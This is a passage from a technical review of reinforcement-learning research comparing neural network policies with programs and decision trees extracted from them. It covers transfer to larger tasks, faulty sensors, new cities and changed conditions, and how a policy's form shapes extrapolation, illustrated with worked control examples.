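The network's 0.04 is far below that, and about what the robot would earn by circling the outer edge once. The edge has 388 of the 9,604 cells (0.04) on the large grid and 20 of the 36 (0.56) on the small one, where the network scored 0.59. The robot may have circled the edge on both grids, but this is a guess from the scores because the paper doesn't describe its route. If the guess is right, the network's behaviour transferred to the large grid but was a poor solution at both sizes.

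### Tighter parking spaces

In Karel, remembering the last action was enough for four of the five tasks. Inala and colleagues designed their state machines for tasks that may require more memory, where the agent has to repeat a manoeuvre as many times as needed.

The main example is a car parked between two others. The state machine printed in the paper has three driving modes, each with a fixed speed and steering angle. In the first, the car drives forward and to the left until it is within 0.31 of the car in front. In the second, it reverses to the right until it is within 0.33 of the car behind, then switches back to the first. Once it has moved far enough sideways to clear the car in front, a third mode straightens it up. The policy doesn't refer to the size of the gap, so in a tighter space the car moves back and forth more times.

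Such a machine is hard to find because a small change to a threshold can alter every later switch. Inala and colleagues use a procedure called adaptive teaching, which alternates between two steps.

1. For each of several starting positions x₀, an optimizer looks for an action sequence τ that maximizes λR(τ) + log p(τ | π, x₀). R(τ) is the reward for the sequence, and p(τ | π, x₀) is the probability that the current state machine π would produce it. The constant λ, which they set to 100, fixes the balance between the two.
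2. The student becomes the state machine that makes the optimizer's sequences most probable. To find it, the algorithm estimates which mode each stretch of driving belongs to, then fits the modes' actions and the thresholds for switching between them.

The second term in step 1 makes the teaching adaptive. Many sequences of turns will get a car out of a given space, and this term favors those that resemble what the student already does. Without it, the optimizer could solve each starting position differently, leaving no common pattern for a small state machine to copy. The state machine is probabilistic during training because otherwise almost every sequence would have probability zero.

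The 2020 study covered eight tasks, and its networks failed on only half of them.

| Task | Training | Test | Did the network transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | Gap of 12–13.5 m | Gap of 11–12 m | No |
| Quadcopter | 40 m obstacle course | 80 m | No |
| Quadcopter, unseen obstacles | 60 m course | 120 m | No |
| Cart-pole | 5 s, pole length 0.5 | 300 s, pole length 1.0 | No |
| Pendulum | 1–1.5 kg | 1.5–5 kg | Yes |
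| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | Masses 0.2–0.5 | Masses 0.5–2 | Yes |
| Mountain car | Engine power 0.0005–0.0015 | 0.0003–0.0005 | Yes |
| Swimmer | Segment length 1 | 0.75 | Yes |

The state machines transferred on all eight, although on the two quadcopter courses they sometimes crashed towards the end. On the course with unseen obstacles, the network had already done badly in training.

The networks failed when the test was longer or required extra manoeuvres, but succeeded when only a physical property changed, perhaps because a rule without memory is enough there. For example, the best policy for the pendulum is to push it in the direction it is already swinging, whether it is heavy or light. Even on these tasks, the state machines were usually faster. The swimmer covered ten units in about 35 seconds with the state machine and 45 with the network. The mountain car was an exception,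 where the network took 215 steps and the state machine took 290.

The state machines also benefited from the optimizer's physics model, while the networks had to learn by trial and error. Inala and colleagues argue that this matters little, because most of the networks mastered the training tasks. They also trained the networks on wider ranges that included tighter gaps. Test performance rose at first, then fell as the networks began to struggle with the training tasks.

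### Three winners in one parking test

Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 networks on the parked-car task with the same gap ranges, 12.0–13.5 in training and 11.0–12.0 in the test. Their networks are deep Q-networks, which estimate the return of each action on a fixed list and choose the action with the highest estimate. They ran each policy from 100 training starts and 100 test starts.

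| | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts solved | 26% | 86% |
| Test starts solved | 16% | 18% |
| Drop | 10 points | 68 points |
| Policies that solved all 100 training starts | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Policies that solved all 100 test starts | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The networks score two points higher on average in testing, but with so few policies that is effectively a tie. The state machines' performance drops much less from training to test, mostly because it was already low in training, where only a quarter of their attempts succeeded.

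Comparing only the policies that mastered training is more informative here. Both state machines in this group also mastered the test, and none of the six networks did. If the kind of policy made no difference, the chance that both successes would be state machines is 1 in 28. This is suggestive, but it rests on two state machines and a strict criterion, under which a network that solved 99 of the 100 test starts would count as a failure.

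Training 30 state machines and discarding those that fail during training should leave about two that handle the tighter gaps, while the same strategy with networks would have produced nothing reliable.

The retest also makes the 2020 result look less dependable. Inala and colleagues reported perfect transfer on this task, but they trained each method five times and kept the run that did best in training. If only 2 in 30 state machines transfer perfectly, a batch of five will include at least one about 29% of the time. Either they were somewhat lucky or their training worked better than it did in the retest.

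Rajabpour and colleagues conclude in the 2026 version of their paper that networks match programs on Parking as well. On the 2025 Parking numbers, this holds only for average success, and they acknowledged in the 2025 version that they could not find a network that reliably transfers on this task. They point out that a decision tree could encode the back-and-forth manoeuvre if it read the last action. Such a policy needs very little memory, so the difficulty seems to be in finding it through training.

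### A maze that calls for a search

Neither Karel nor Parking clearly separates programs from networks, so Rajabpour and colleagues proposed SparseMaze, a task they expected would. It is a Karel maze with corridors two cells wide. The extra width breaks the simple wall-following rule, because a robot that starts with no wall on its right keeps turning right and stepping, circling the same four cells forever.

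The programs came from FunSearch, a method that repeatedly prompts a language model to improve on earlier programs and scores each new one by running it. After 21 rounds, the model (Qwen 2.5-Coder) had written a breadth-first search. This standard algorithm keeps a queue of cells to examine and works through all cells one step from the start, then all cells two steps away, and so on, so the path it records to the goal is a shortest one. The program scored 1.00 on both 20×20 and 100×100 mazes. Recurrent networks, averaged over 30 seeds, scored 0.09 on the smaller mazes and 0.11 on the larger ones.

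The gap is large, but it reveals little about transfer because the networks never learned the small mazes and so had no skill to transfer. The program's score of 1.00 also comes from a single run of FunSearch. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), which used a language model to evolve programs for a simulated lunar lander, found that the programs varied more than networks and tended either to succeed decisively or to fail completely. One success is therefore weak evidence of how often the method works.

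The program also had far more information. The prompt included instructions for reading the complete wall map and the goal's position, and the printed program uses both to plan the whole route before the robot moves. Rajabpour and colleagues, however, describe the task as one in which an agent senses only the cells around it. They acknowledge that breadth-first search assumes an agent can "jump around" the maze, since the next cell in the queue may be far from the last one. The program can make these jumps on the map without moving the robot, but a robot without a map would have to walk back through the maze each time.

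It is also unclear whether the task requires a queue, because the reward is 1 for reaching the goal by any route. A robot that first walked up to a wall, turned left and only then started following it would avoid the four-cell trap. If the maze has no free-standing walls, the robot should eventually pass through every cell. It would only have to remember whether it had found a wall yet, which a recurrent network could store. A fairer test would give the map to both sides or neither, and would reward only short routes.

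*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), in which language models write policies, also provides rich inputs. It gives the programs the full state of the environment and a ready-made breadth-first search, and describes this access as a deliberate design choice. Scaling up a route-finding task in this setup therefore tests code that people supplied as well as code that the model wrote.

Networks can still fail when they have full information. In *COvolve* (2026), a language model writes both the policies and a series of increasingly hard environments. Networks trained on these tasks with full observations scored close to zero on the harder grid worlds, which is again a failure to learn rather than to transfer. The language model also consistently failed when the researchers asked it to write a policy directly for the hardest environment, without the easier ones first.

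In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong et al. (2026) trained models to find shortest paths, then varied the map and the length of the problem separately. The models did well on unseen maps but consistently failed on problems longer than those in training. Neither more reinforcement learning nor more computation at test time removed that limit. Because these models had learned the task, the result is evidence of a real failure to scale, unlike the SparseMaze result. A correct breadth-first search has no such limit, because it repeats the same few instructions however long the path is.

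## Do extracted policies withstand faulty sensors, unusual starts and changed conditions?

Researchers have tested extracted policies on broken sensors, unfamiliar internet links and traffic in new cities, usually against the networks they came from. This evidence is therefore stronger than the evidence on scaling, which lacks such direct comparisons. The extracted policies win several of these tests by wide margins, though in some cases the advantage comes from a safety filter that the teacher network lacked, or from a change of teacher.

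### Blocked sensors

In the 2018 racing study, Verma and colleagues also tested the policies with faulty sensors. During the race, two of the 29 sensors, engine speed (RPM) and position on the track (TrackPos), returned either the correct reading or, with a fixed probability, a null reading. The table shows how many metres each policy drove on its own training track before crashing.

| Track | Chance of a null reading | Network | Program |
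|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 50% | 21 m | 1,976 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | 90% | 17 m | 200 m |
| Aalborg | 50% | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| Aalborg | 90% | 20 m | 287 m |

Verma and colleagues chose these two sensors because the programs depend on them. The network still had 27 working sensors, but these would give it an advantage over the program only if it had learned to rely on them when others fail. The paper describes blocked readings only as a test condition, so the network was probably trained without them and wouldn't have learned to do this. A network trained with randomly blocked sensors might do much better.

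The program wasn't trained on null readings either, and its formula doesn't make it obviously safe. Suppose a null reading arrives as 0 when the car's TrackPos is 0.02, just to one side of the centre line. The Aalborg steering program multiplies the latest change in TrackPos by 49.98, so the drop from 0.02 to 0 turns the wheel to full lock. When the true reading returns, the same term turns the wheel to full lock the other way. Each jerk lasts one time step and the two roughly cancel, so the car may wobble without leaving the road.

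A null RPM reading would do more harm. The gap to the target would be 0.40, and the throttle would open fully for as long as the nulls lasted. At a 90% chance of a null, the throttle would be fully open most of the time, which would fit the much earlier crashes. This explanation depends on how the software represents a null. It suggests that the program withstands faulty readings because of the particular way its errors cancel, and that a different program might not.

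### Small errors in the readings

A sensor can also be slightly wrong. Bastani and colleagues call a policy π ε-robust at a state s₀ if it chooses the same action at every state whose readings all lie within ε of those in s₀:

π(s) = π(s₀) whenever |sᵢ − s₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i.

For a decision tree, a computer can find the largest such ε exactly. For each leaf whose action differs from π(s₀), it solves a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The solution is the smallest ε for which some state within ε of s₀ passes all the threshold tests on the path to that leaf. The smallest ε over all these leaves is the tree's robustness at s₀.

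Suppose a tree keeps the car straight when TrackPos is 0.15 and speed is 0.5. One leaf steers back towards the centre if TrackPos is above 0.2, which is 0.05 away. Another brakes if TrackPos is at most 0.2 and speed is above 0.8, which is 0.3 away. The tree's robustness at this state is 0.05, because a larger error could change the action.

Bastani and colleagues measured the robustness of a 769-node tree that VIPER had extracted for the Atari game Pong. The tree won every point, as its teacher did. Its robustness at five randomly chosen states ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each calculation took under three seconds. The ball's position is probably in pixels, since the readings come from screen images. If so, misplacing the ball by one pixel could change the action where robustness is 0.5.

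Bastani and colleagues then ran Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, on a network at the same five states. Four of the checks took between 12 and 649 seconds, and the fifth was still running after an hour. This network was not the tree's teacher, which plays from screen images. They report how long the checks took but not how robust the network was, so their result shows that a tree is easier to check than a network, but not that it is more robust.

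Even a measured difference in ε would be hard to interpret. A policy that always moves the paddle up is perfectly robust by this measure but loses every game. Any tree that uses more than one action also has states right beside a threshold, where its robustness is close to zero. Five random states give little evidence of how often a game reaches such states.

### Starting away from the balance point

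In the cart-pole task, a cart moves along a rail to keep a pole upright. A controller is stable if the cart and pole always settle back to the balance point when they start within some region around it. Bastani and colleagues trained a network on this task and extracted a decision tree from the network. Both earned the full reward of 200, but neither was stable. The reward required only that the pole stay above a certain height, so a policy could let the pole sway indefinitely and still earn the full reward.

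Bastani and colleagues then extracted a tree from a different teacher, an iterative linear quadratic regulator. This control theory method computes actions from a model of the physics and is guaranteed to be stable near the balance point. The new tree has one threshold test and two leaves, each with a linear formula for the force on the cart. It also earned a reward of 200, and this time they could prove stability.

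The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which behaves like energy. It is zero at the balance point, positive everywhere else in the region, and decreases along every path the system can take, so the system must end up at the balance point. The proven region includes every start with the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity all within 0.03 of zero. The proof applies to a polynomial approximation of the physics, which is very accurate for such small movements.

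A tree probably inherits some stability from its teacher, but these two trees differed in their available actions and kind of leaf as well as in their teacher. The first could only push left or right with a fixed force, so it could never hold the cart still, whereas the second could push as gently as it needed to.

The proof is also little help in predicting how the policy handles unusual starts. In another cart-pole test in the same paper, the starting values range up to 0.05 from zero, already outside the proof's box of 0.03. The experiment does show that extraction didn't fix a weakness that the reward had failed to penalize. Extraction can also add a weakness, as it did with a tree for a toy version of Pong.

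### Unfamiliar internet links

Congestion control software decides how fast a computer sends data. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, and sending too fast creates queues and lost packets. Sharan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control*, trained a neural network for this task using the method of an earlier system, Aurora. They recorded the network's decisions and searched for a program of formulas and if-then tests that reproduced them. The program can also keep a flag between steps that marks whether the connection is recovering from an overload.

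The training links carried 100 to 500 packets per second, about 1 to 6 megabits per second (Mbps) at the usual packet size, with delays of 50 to 500 milliseconds. Sharan and colleagues tested outside this range. One test link had a capacity of 30 Mbps and lost 1% or 2% of its packets at random (the paper gives both figures). The other alternated between 20 and 40 Mbps every five seconds. Both had a delay of 30 milliseconds. The table gives the average squared gap between the ideal sending rate and the actual one, so lower is better.

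| Policy | Random losses | Changing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora network | 26.3 | 53.2 |
| Aurora network with half its weights removed | 27.4 | 61.9 |
| One program | 7.3 | 85.0 |
| Four programs with a switch | 4.1 | 43.8 |

The single program beat the network on the link with random losses but did worse on the link with changing capacity. The score squares throughput, which magnifies the program's lead on the first link, where it averaged 28.4 Mbps and the network 27.6. Removing half the network's weights did not help on either link, so making a policy smaller is not enough to make it more robust.

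The version with four programs beat the neural network on both links, but its programs weren't extracted from that network. Sharan and colleagues sorted network conditions into four groups according to how well the first neural network did in them, then trained a new one for each group and extracted a program from each. In use, a simple classifier picks the program whose group best matches the current readings. The improvement could come from the four specialized neural networks, and the obvious test would be to have the same classifier choose among them instead of the programs.

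Sharan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of distillation from the effect of writing the policy as formulas. They distilled the Aurora network into a network half its size, then distilled that smaller network into a program. The average returns were 832 for the original, 641 for the small network and 687 for the program. They take the program's 7% gain over the small network as evidence that formulas help generalization. I think this is weak support, because it comes from one chain of policies and the program still falls well short of the original network. Distilling both the small network and the program directly from the original would be more informative.

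### A live phone network and mobile robots

Open RAN is a design for mobile phone networks that lets outside software control the radio equipment. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extracted policies for two jobs in such a network and ran them on a live indoor 5G system with 14 phones. One policy is a set of formulas that divides radio capacity among three classes of traffic. The other is a short list of if-then rules that decides when a phone should switch to a different cell. Both use a few summary measures, such as demand or signal quality, instead of the raw readings.

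With their parameters frozen, the students earned 78% and 87% of their teachers' rewards. Decision trees fitted to the raw readings did much worse, earning a median of about half the teacher's reward on the first job and about 60% on the second.

The students beat their teachers on service quality, but with the help of an action shield that Lu and colleagues added. The shield corrects actions that break fixed limits and replaces risky ones with past actions that worked in similar conditions. The table shows its effect on the capacity-sharing job.

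| Policy | Reward (teacher = 1) | Phones with too little throughput | Phones with too much delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, no shield | 1.00 | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| Formulas with shield | 0.78 | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Formulas without shield | 0.62 | 17.6% | 15.8% |
| Small network in place of the formulas | 0.87 | 2.9% | 1.8% |

Without the shield, the formulas missed the throughput target more than twice as often as the teacher and the delay target about ten times as often. The last row shows a neural network student that receives the same summary measures as the formulas. It earned more reward than the formulas on this task and almost exactly the same reward as the rules on the cell-switching task. The students worked on the same phone network as their teachers, so these results measure how well they imitate under live traffic rather than how well they transfer.

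Studies of robot navigation have a similar complication, because the researchers edit the trees after extracting them. In *MSVIPER*, Roth, Liang and colleagues (2022) modified VIPER to collect examples from several training scenarios instead of one. In a simulated obstacle course, their tree earned a reward of 0.30 per time step and its teacher earned 0.29. The tree from ordinary VIPER earned 0.23 and was more than six times as large. In a harder task, where the robot had to leave a room, find a person and follow them around a warehouse, the MSVIPER tree earned 0.19 and its teacher earned 0.46.

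Roth and colleagues then tested their trees on real wheeled robots, indoors among moving people and outdoors on rough ground. They report up to 95% less freezing and oscillation indoors, and up to 17% less vibration and oscillation outdoors. But they had first edited the trees with algorithms that, for example, replace "stop" with "turn" in leaves that could leave the robot stuck. Manocha (2021) describes an earlier navigation system that also edits an extracted tree to reduce these faults. These results are good evidence that people can repair a tree without retraining it, but they don't show that an unedited tree works better in the real world than the network it came from.

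### Traffic signals in other cities

The largest set of paired transfer tests comes from a study of traffic lights, *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (2026). Xie, Zhang and colleagues extracted programs from five kinds of neural controller and tested them in simulation on seven road networks, from single junctions in Hangzhou to a grid of 48 junctions in Manhattan.

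Each program is a formula that scores signal phases, which are sets of movements that can safely have a green light together. The phase with the highest score gets the green. A language model writes and revises candidate formulas, and the search keeps those with the best combination of fidelity and travel time. The search also fits small corrections for each junction to bring the program closer to its teacher. Xie and colleagues set these corrections to zero when they move the program to another city, so only the formula transfers.

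Two kinds of controller could not be used in other cities because their outputs fit only one set of signal phases. For the other three, Xie and colleagues ran each policy on the six road networks other than its own. The programs matched or beat their teachers in 84% to 91% of these tests and reduced travel time by an average of 33% to 54%, depending on the teacher and on how the program chose phases.

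Xie and colleagues point out that some of this gain may reflect how badly the teachers did after the move. For example, MPLight networks trained on one Hangzhou junction averaged 792 seconds per trip elsewhere, while the programs extracted from them averaged 256.

A better standard is a neural network trained on the road network used for the test, and the paper's figures allow this comparison for MPLight. Programs extracted from MPLight averaged 233 seconds per trip on road networks they had not trained on, about the same as the 234 seconds that MPLight networks averaged where they had trained. Matching locally trained networks is a much stronger result than beating a teacher network that has failed. However, the local networks are a weak standard in Los Angeles, where they averaged 588 seconds and programs extracted there from another controller, FRAP, took 410.

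The MPLight programs use the same information as their teachers, so extra inputs don't explain the result. The language model doesn't seem to be essential either. Xie and colleagues gave the same MPLight recordings to three other program-search methods, and the median trip on unseen road networks took 221 to 235 seconds, compared with 217 for their own method. The averages differed more, at 275 to 306 seconds for the other methods and 233 for theirs, because the other methods failed badly more often.

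One of those three methods was an adaptation of π-Light. *π-Light* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that its programs transferred between cities better than neural controllers. Those programs came from tree search without a neural teacher, so the paper did not compare them with networks they were extracted from.

It is less clear how much the programs gained from the networks they were extracted from. One program that Xie and colleagues print in full favours phases with high pressure, meaning long queues before the junction and short ones after it. This is close to MaxPressure, a rule engineers designed by hand that needs no training, and such a rule makes sense at almost any junction.

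Xie and colleagues selected programs for travel time as well as for fidelity to their teachers. These programs agreed with their teachers on 64% of decisions, and their travel times on the training road networks were 8% better than the teachers'. When the researchers selected for fidelity alone, agreement rose to 68%, but travel times were 14% worse than the teachers'.

The programs' advantage was much smaller when the change was a disturbance on a familiar road network. Xie and colleagues froze each program and its neural teacher and gave both the same traffic. Partway through, they either raised demand by half or closed every entry lane on the busiest approach to simulate an accident. Across 420 pairs, travel times were 1.1% shorter on average with the programs, which matched or beat their teachers in 223 cases (53%). If each case were a coin toss, a result at least this good would occur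 about one time in nine. In undisturbed traffic, the programs had averaged a 3.3% improvement and matched or beaten their teachers 61% of the time, so the disturbances seem to have narrowed their lead.

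## How does a policy's form decide what it does in states it never saw?

Training data determine a policy's actions only in the states they cover. In other states, the action depends on how the policy's form extrapolates. A decision tree with a constant action in each leaf repeats the action of its outermost leaf, a formula keeps applying the same equation, and a neural network usually extrapolates linearly, with a slope that training may have done little to determine. A small control problem shows how this difference alone can make an extracted policy better or worse than the network it came from.

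### One system, three policies

The state of the system is a single number x, and the goal is to keep it near 0. At each step the policy picks an action u, and the next state is

x′ = 1.2x + u.

With no action, the state x grows by 20% per step. The teacher is a ReLU network, whose units output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise, so the graph of its output is made up of straight pieces. It was trained on states between −1 and 1, where it takes the action u = −0.8x and so shrinks x to 0.4x at each step. Suppose its slope flattens from −0.8 to −0.1 at the edges of that range.

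Two students imitate this teacher. One is a tree that splits at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and outputs the teacher's average action in each of its four leaves (0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6). The other is the one-line program u = −0.8x. Between −1 and 1, the program matches the teacher exactly and the tree is never off by more than 0.2.

| Policy | Action above x = 1 | Next state | Recovers from |
|---|---|---|---|
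| Four-leaf tree | −0.6 | 1.2x − 0.6 | Starts below 3 |
| Network (teacher) | −0.1x − 0.7 | 1.1x − 0.7 | Starts below 7 |
| Linear program | −0.8x | 0.4x | Any start |

"Recovers" means x returns to the training range and stays there. Each limit is the point where the next state equals the current one. For the tree, 1.2x − 0.6 = x at x = 3, so x shrinks if it starts below 3 and grows if it starts above 3. Negative starting values have the same limits with the sign reversed.

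Starting from x = 4, the tree fails and the network it was extracted from succeeds. The tree's next states are 4.2, 4.44 and 4.73, while the network's are 3.7, 3.37 and 3.01, and the network is back in the training range after eight steps. Starting from x = 8, the same network fails and the linear program extracted from it succeeds. The network moves to 8.1, 8.21 and 8.33, while the program moves to 3.2, 1.28 and 0.51. A researcher who ran only one of these paired comparisons could conclude that extraction harms transfer or that it helps, depending on which one they ran.

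Close imitation doesn't guarantee good control even inside the training range. The tree's smallest action is 0.2, so it never settles at the target, 0, but hovers within 0.2 of it. Networks can have a similar problem. *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang, 2021) found that some networks with high test accuracy fail to stabilize the system they control. The paper fixed this with architectures that approximate a linear rule near the target.

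### What sets the network's last slope

The result depends heavily on the assumed slope of −0.1. If the slope beyond 1 is −k, with k below 0.2, the network recovers from starting points below (0.8 − k)/(0.2 − k). That limit is 4 if the network is flat beyond 1, 7 for k = 0.1 and 13 for k = 0.15. There is no limit for k from 0.2 up to 2.2, but above 2.2 the slope is so steep that the policy overshoots by more each time. All these networks behave identically between −1 and 1, so no test in that range could distinguish them.

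A network fitted directly to −0.8x would probably keep about that slope outside the training range, rather than such a flat one, and do as well as the program. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that outside that range, the output of a two-layer ReLU network quickly becomes linear along any direction away from the origin. It also finds that networks continue linear targets well.

Extrapolation is more likely to fail when the right action follows a curve. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, give the example of a ReLU network fitted to x² between −3 and 3. Above 3, the network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9, so at x = 6 it outputs about 27 instead of 36, and the error keeps growing. They argue that a network can extrapolate perfectly only if it can represent the target exactly and its training data include every corner, where the target's slope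 changes abruptly. A ReLU network trained on both sides of the corner in |x| continues the function almost perfectly, but one trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth can't continue the other 47.

Sigmoid units, by contrast, level off at both ends. When Rocha and colleagues used them, the network's output flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the right actions, so the slope is harder to predict. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (2024) analyses linear systems like the one above and finds that success from new starting states depends on whether the system carries the agent from its training starts into other states. When it does, the learned linear controller typically also works from starts it never saw. Neural controllers for a pendulum and a quadcopter often did too, although other controllers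 exist that fit the training starts and fail elsewhere. A network can therefore work from new starts even when the training data don't guarantee it.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that, far from the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess it could make without seeing the input. According to Rocha and colleagues, this drift is typical of networks with many inputs, normalization layers or bounded outputs, while straight-line growth is typical of small networks with unbounded outputs. In the example, the teacher's training actions average 0, so a network that drifted in this way would gradually stop acting and x would grow unchecked.

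### When actions have a limit

Now suppose no action can exceed 0.6 in either direction. Above x = 1, all three policies choose the action −0.6, so the next state is 1.2x − 0.6 and all three have the same limit of 3. No other policy could do better, because at x = 3 the strongest available action only just cancels the growth.

The linear program's advantage thus depended on very large actions. From x = 8 it needs u = −6.4, eight times the largest action its teacher used in training. Many real controls have limits. The TORCS steering program, for instance, follows its formula only up to full lock, after which a larger error does not change the steering.

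With several state variables, policies can differ even when they push as hard as they can, because the timing and direction of the push matter. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) compares a neural controller with a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear rule, from 10,000 simulated starts of a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. The network stabilized every sampled start that the LQR did, plus some that the LQR did not. The paper attributes this partly to the network taking the motors' limits into account, which the LQR does not do. With higher limits, the LQR could stabilize many of the remaining starts. Neither controller was extracted from the other, so the comparison did not test extraction, but it shows that a simple formula does not necessarily recover from more states than a network.

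Many policies instead choose from a short list of actions. A ReLU network of this kind scores each action and picks the one with the highest score. Along any straight line away from the training range, each score eventually changes at a constant rate, so beyond some point the same action always has the highest score. The network then repeats that action, as a tree does. The network and the tree can still differ in which action they repeat and how far out they last switch actions.

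### What VIPER's guarantee covers

Bastani and colleagues prove a guarantee for the method behind VIPER, and it is easy to mistake it for a promise about transfer. With high probability, at least one of the students from its N rounds satisfies

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + Tε + Õ(1).

- J is a cost, namely the policy's expected return from the starting state with a minus sign, so lower is better.
- T is the number of steps in an episode.
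- ε is the lowest average loss that any single policy of the allowed kind achieves on the states the students visited. A disagreement with the teacher counts in proportion to the return that the worst action in that state would lose.
- Õ(1) is a remainder that stays bounded as episodes get longer, apart from logarithmic factors.

For example, if an episode has 200 steps and ε is 0.02, the student's return is lower than its teacher's by at most 4 points plus the remainder.

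Bastani and colleagues use an invented corridor to show why the weighting matters. The teacher walks left and turns downward one step before the end to reach a reward of T. A student that always walks left disagrees with the teacher in only one of the states it visits, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. Another student always walks right and disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, yet it earns less than one point below T, so choosing between the students by fidelity alone would select the worse one.

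Every term in the guarantee refers to one environment, with fixed dynamics and a fixed starting state. In the example above, the tree can satisfy a bound of this kind for starts between −1 and 1 and still fail from x = 4, because no state near 4 contributes to ε. The bound also limits only how much worse the student can be, so it doesn't rule out the linear program's success from x = 8.

Gathering data in the new environment would extend the guarantee there, but the guarantee would still be relative to the teacher's performance. The teacher fails from x = 8, so a student that does only as well would fail from there too.

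Even in the original environment, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to trees. Its proof requires a convex loss, one with no false minima, and decision trees don't have one. Bastani and colleagues therefore describe the tree-growing step in VIPER as a heuristic. The theorem also requires a number of rounds that grows with T² times the square of the largest possible loss. If one mistake can lose all 200 points of a 200-step episode, that product is 1.6 billion, while Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds for Pong.

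### A ReLU network is also a tree

The teacher in the worked example has an exact equivalent as a decision tree with three leaves:

- If x is above 1, play −0.1x − 0.7.
- If x is below −1, play −0.1x + 0.7.
- Otherwise, play −0.8x.

Any ReLU network with a finite number of units can be converted into a decision tree, and *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) gives a procedure for doing so. Each hidden unit is either active or inactive, and once the active units are known, the network reduces to one linear formula. The tree tests the units one after another. Each test compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, which makes a slanted split, and each leaf holds the linear formula for its pattern of active units. The depth of the tree equals the number of hidden units.

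The teacher needs four such units, since

u = −0.8 · max(0, x) + 0.8 · max(0, −x) + 0.7 · max(0, x − 1) − 0.7 · max(0, −x − 1).

A full tree of depth four has 16 leaves. Most are impossible to reach, such as the one that requires x to be both above 1 and below −1. Deleting the unreachable leaves and merging those with the same formula gives the three above.

In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) converts a small network trained on y = x² between −2.5 and 2.5 into an equivalent decision tree, and reduces its 16 leaves to five. The leaf for x above 1 has the formula 3.47x − 2.83 and no upper boundary, so at x = 10 it returns about 32 instead of 100. The tree makes the network's behaviour outside the training range easy to read but doesn't improve it.

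*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves the equivalence. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) show how to skip impossible branches while building the tree for a controller that chooses from a list of actions. The tree's size then grows only polynomially with the width of the network's widest hidden layer, provided the numbers of inputs, outputs and layers stay fixed. They converted each of their controllers for two small control tasks in under a minute.

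A tree that chooses the same action as the network in every state will succeed and fail in the same states, so the tree form alone can't make a policy generalize better.

Pruning can change this. Orfanos and Lelis also propose deleting every branch that the network doesn't reach while it runs in its environment. In the worked example, that removes both outer leaves, so u = −0.8x applies everywhere and the policy recovers from any start. The pruned tree acts identically to the network on every training state and does better from x = 8. The improvement is partly luck, because a deleted branch could equally have held the right response to a rare emergency. Orfanos and Lelis tested their pruned trees only on the training tasks, so their results don't show whether pruning more often helps or hurts in new states.

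The equivalence has limits. Aytekin points out that a network with smooth units would need a tree with infinitely many branches. A recurrent network has an equivalent tree only for a fixed number of steps. Orfanos and Lelis note that their translation can't produce loops, so its programs can't repeat a search or a manoeuvre as often as the task requires.

### Size, splits, leaves and inputs

When neither policy has loops or memory, the differences between an extracted tree and its teacher must come from features more specific than one being a tree and the other a network.

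Adding leaves to the tree in the worked example raises its limit, but never above 4, because its outermost action can't exceed the teacher's largest training action of 0.8 in magnitude. With eight equal leaves instead of four, the outermost action becomes −0.7 and the limit rises from 3 to 3.5. A bigger tree copies the teacher better between −1 and 1 but still falls well short of the teacher's limit of 7.

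The type of split has a larger effect. VIPER's trees test one reading at a time, with thresholds inside the training range, so they treat any reading beyond that range as if it were at the edge. Suppose the right rule is to push left when position plus twice velocity is above 0, and both readings stayed between −1 and 1 in training. At position 3 and velocity −1, the sum is 1, so the rule pushes left. The tree responds as if the position were 1, where the sum is −1, and pushes right. A single slanted split, which tests the weighted sum directly, would follow the rule however far the readings were outside the training range.

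A tree's leaves can hold constants or formulas, and formulas often help even on the training task. Orfanos and Lelis compared VIPER trees, which have constant leaves, with a version that has linear leaves on eight control tasks, with three runs per method. The linear version scored higher on six of them, including a walking task where it scored 4,600 and the constant version scored 771. Both kinds of tree imitated neural networks, but the comparison is between the trees and does not test transfer.

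Linear leaves are risky outside the training distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) describes constant leaves as flat and ordinary linear ones as overconfident, and proposes leaves whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. *Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT* (2023) treats extreme predictions outside the training range as a known problem and truncates them to values from within it. Truncation is sensible for prediction but can hurt control. For example, the program u = −0.8x recovers from any start, but if u is held at −0.8 beyond x = 1, it recovers only from starts below 4.

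Bastani and colleagues proved that their cart-pole tree with linear leaves is stable, but the proof covers only states that reach the same leaf as the balance point. They therefore suggest growing trees that split farther from that point.

Finally, the policies may use different inputs. Suppose a second sensor always reads 0 in training. The network's weight on it then stays at its random initial value, say 0.3. If the sensor reads 4 on a new track, it adds 1.2 to every action, and the teacher in the worked example loses control even from x = 0. A tree can't split on a reading that never varied, so the sensor doesn't affect it, and a program that doesn't use the sensor is also unaffected. The same would be true of a network without that input, so separating this effect from the others requires experiments that vary which inputs the policies use.

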